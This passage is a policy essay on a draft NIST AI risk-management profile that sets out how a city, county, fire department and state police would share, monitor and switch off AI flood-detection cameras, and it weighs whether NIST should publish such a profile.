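| 4.3: Testing, incidents and information sharing | The other agencies find out about a failure when they ask why the alerts have stopped. | The duty officer calls all three within 15 minutes of discovering a failure and sends a written account within three days. The agencies hold a joint drill before each rainy season. |
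| 5.1: Outside feedback | The city opened a comment form after launch and didn't consult the other agencies. | The agencies comment before any new contract, and 30 days before a change to the system's purpose, setting or software. Residents comment before the city invites bids, before any change of purpose, and after each rainy season. |
| 6.2: Contingency plans | Staff call the vendor. | Crews patrol the ten most dangerous locations under a joint plan that assigns each one to an agency. |

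The Playbook's advice supports many of these entries. NIST suggests that an inventory can include contact details and incident response plans, and that executives can set up committees to oversee AI risk. It also warns that risk management will be less effective if people lack clear information about "responsibilities and chains of command." The draft extends this advice from one organization to several.

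**Switching the system off.** NIST asks in the Playbook whether the person who receives a concern has the authority to "modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI." The draft gives that authority to a role, the duty officer, because any named employee will sometimes be asleep or on vacation.

Switching off the cameras without warning could be dangerous, even though stopping an AI system is often the cautious choice, because the other agencies may assume that no alerts means no floods. The draft therefore lets any agency stop using the alerts, but not switch off a system that the others rely on. During a flood, the commanders could still jointly ask the duty officer to switch it off.

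The heads of the four agencies might meet twice a year and never agree on a tolerance, so the profile needs a default. For example, the sensitive setting could apply for up to 60 days, during which any agency that wants that setting helps check the extra alarms. If the heads still disagree after that, the boards or officials above each agency have to decide and publish their reasons.

A permanent default in favor of more alerts would be a mistake. When only one alert in 193 is real, people may stop taking the alerts seriously, and detecting a flood doesn't help if nobody checks the alert.

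**Discovering a failure.** The 15-minute limit is useful only if somebody notices the problem. Each camera could send a signal every minute to confirm that it is running. This would reveal dead cameras, but not cameras that are running and still miss floods. To find those, the agencies would have to compare the alerts with emergency calls after each storm.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness* (2026), which reports on a 2025 roundtable, describes late detection as a common problem with AI incidents and warns that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only." A written profile could easily add to this capacity on paper, so the draft includes a drill.

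GOVERN 5.1 sets no deadlines for consulting people, so the draft adds them. Residents may know about an underpass that floods every winter but isn't on the city's list. They may also ask whether the state police could use the cameras to read license plates. The draft would treat that use as a change of purpose, so the city would have to consult residents and the other agencies first. In an emergency, the duty officer could change the setting immediately and explain the decision afterward.

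**Warning the public.** Domestic Preparedness, a publication on emergency management, describes a scenario in which an AI system sends flood alerts and evacuation routes directly to people's phones. Residents start to leave before officials have issued a warning. An early alert could save lives, but it could also fill the roads fire engines need. Under the draft, alerts go only to agencies, and the county issues public warnings. If the vendor later offered alerts for residents, all four agencies would have to consider the change.

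If the cameras are unavailable and the transportation and fire departments have no joint plan, each might expect the other to patrol the underpasses.

The agencies don't have to close every gap at once. NIST points out that comparing the current and target profiles can help them estimate the staff and money they need. They could exchange phone numbers and adopt the 15-minute rule within a week, at almost no cost. Agreeing on a tolerance will probably take months, and the patrols may require money for overtime.

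### One night under the draft

Suppose forecasters predict heavy rain. At 6 p.m. the duty officer switches to the sensitive setting without further discussion, because the agencies agreed on the rule in the fall.

At 10 p.m. the agencies form a unified command. The fire department, the county and the state police are obvious members. The transportation department neither rescues people nor issues warnings, but the commanders need someone who can explain what the cameras show and change the settings, so they include the duty officer's supervisor.

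At 1:10 a.m. a fault freezes the images from eight cameras on the east side. The last images show dry streets, so the map looks reassuring. At 1:12 the duty officer sees that the confirmation signals have stopped, and by 1:20 has called all three agencies. The commanders follow the joint plan and send patrols to the most dangerous underpasses on the east side. Under the current profile, they might not have learned of any trouble until a stranded driver called.

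The cameras start working again at 3 a.m. The duty officer compares their images with what the patrols see before telling the agencies to rely on the alerts again. Three days later, the department sends its written account, and the four agencies can decide whether the vendor needs to do anything differently.

The response that night could also go badly under the draft. An officer trying to restore the cameras has less time to make phone calls, and a small city may have nobody else on duty. The county's dispatch center might be better placed to notify everyone, and a drill would be a good way to test that.

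### Whether NIST should publish a profile

The main argument for a NIST profile is that it would make agencies' arrangements comparable. A county emergency office may work with a dozen cities. If each has its own definition of a flood, a failure and an urgent call, the county's dispatchers have to remember twelve sets of rules. Common definitions would also let cities compare results, since a 90% detection rate in one city is of little use to its neighbor if the two count different events as floods.

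Small cities would benefit too. A large city can pay lawyers and engineers to negotiate with the county, but a city with two engineers may not know which questions to ask. A profile would list those questions and could give the city more influence. Its engineers would find it easier to ask the state police for notice within 15 minutes if a national profile recommended it.

A national profile is harder to write because state laws differ on who can order an evacuation, which records agencies must keep and what data they can share. California's restrictions on sharing license plate data, for example, would affect the use of images from the flood cameras. NIST would have to leave many answers blank, including some of the most important.

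A profile could still include a blank for agencies to fill in, such as "The person who may switch off the system is ____." That sentence applies in every state, and agencies that can't complete it have discovered a problem. NIST could ask agencies to decide this and let local law determine the answer, much as it does elsewhere in the framework.

Added paperwork is a more serious concern. Even San José found the framework overwhelming in places. A city might eventually have to read the framework, the Generative AI Profile and the infrastructure profile before reaching the one on coordinated response. If the new profile were as long as the Generative AI Profile, many small cities would probably never read it. NIST could avoid this by limiting the profile to a few subcategories and a page or two of questions.

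The best argument against a NIST profile is that interagency agreements can serve the same purpose. Public agencies already sign agreements to lend each other fire engines and share data. Unlike a profile on its own, an agreement can be binding, and it can specify who pays for the patrols and who is liable for a mistake. The four agencies in the example could sign one next month without waiting for NIST.

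The agencies should probably sign a data-sharing agreement, but it will cover only the issues they think to include. A standard agreement might specify who can see the images and how long the agencies keep them, but omit a limit on false alarms and a requirement to call the other agencies when a camera freezes. A profile could list the questions the agencies need to answer, and the agreement could make their answers binding.

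The GovAI Coalition or FEMA could also write those questions. The coalition has hundreds of member agencies and experience with templates, and might finish sooner than NIST. FEMA knows more about emergencies. NIST's advantage is that it maintains the framework and can keep the profile consistent with the revised version. It would make sense for the three to work together.

There is little evidence so far that a profile would improve an emergency response. NIST could test a draft profile before publishing it widely. Several groups of agencies, including some from small cities, could run the same flood exercise with and without the draft. Observers would record how long it took every agency to learn of a camera failure, and whether agencies gave conflicting instructions. If the draft made no difference, cities would be better off spending the time on drills.

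If it did help, NIST should publish a short version, preferably as a supplement to its planned infrastructure profile, whose concept note already calls for shared definitions. The supplement would also need to cover services outside critical infrastructure, such as software for benefit claims that a city and a county can share.
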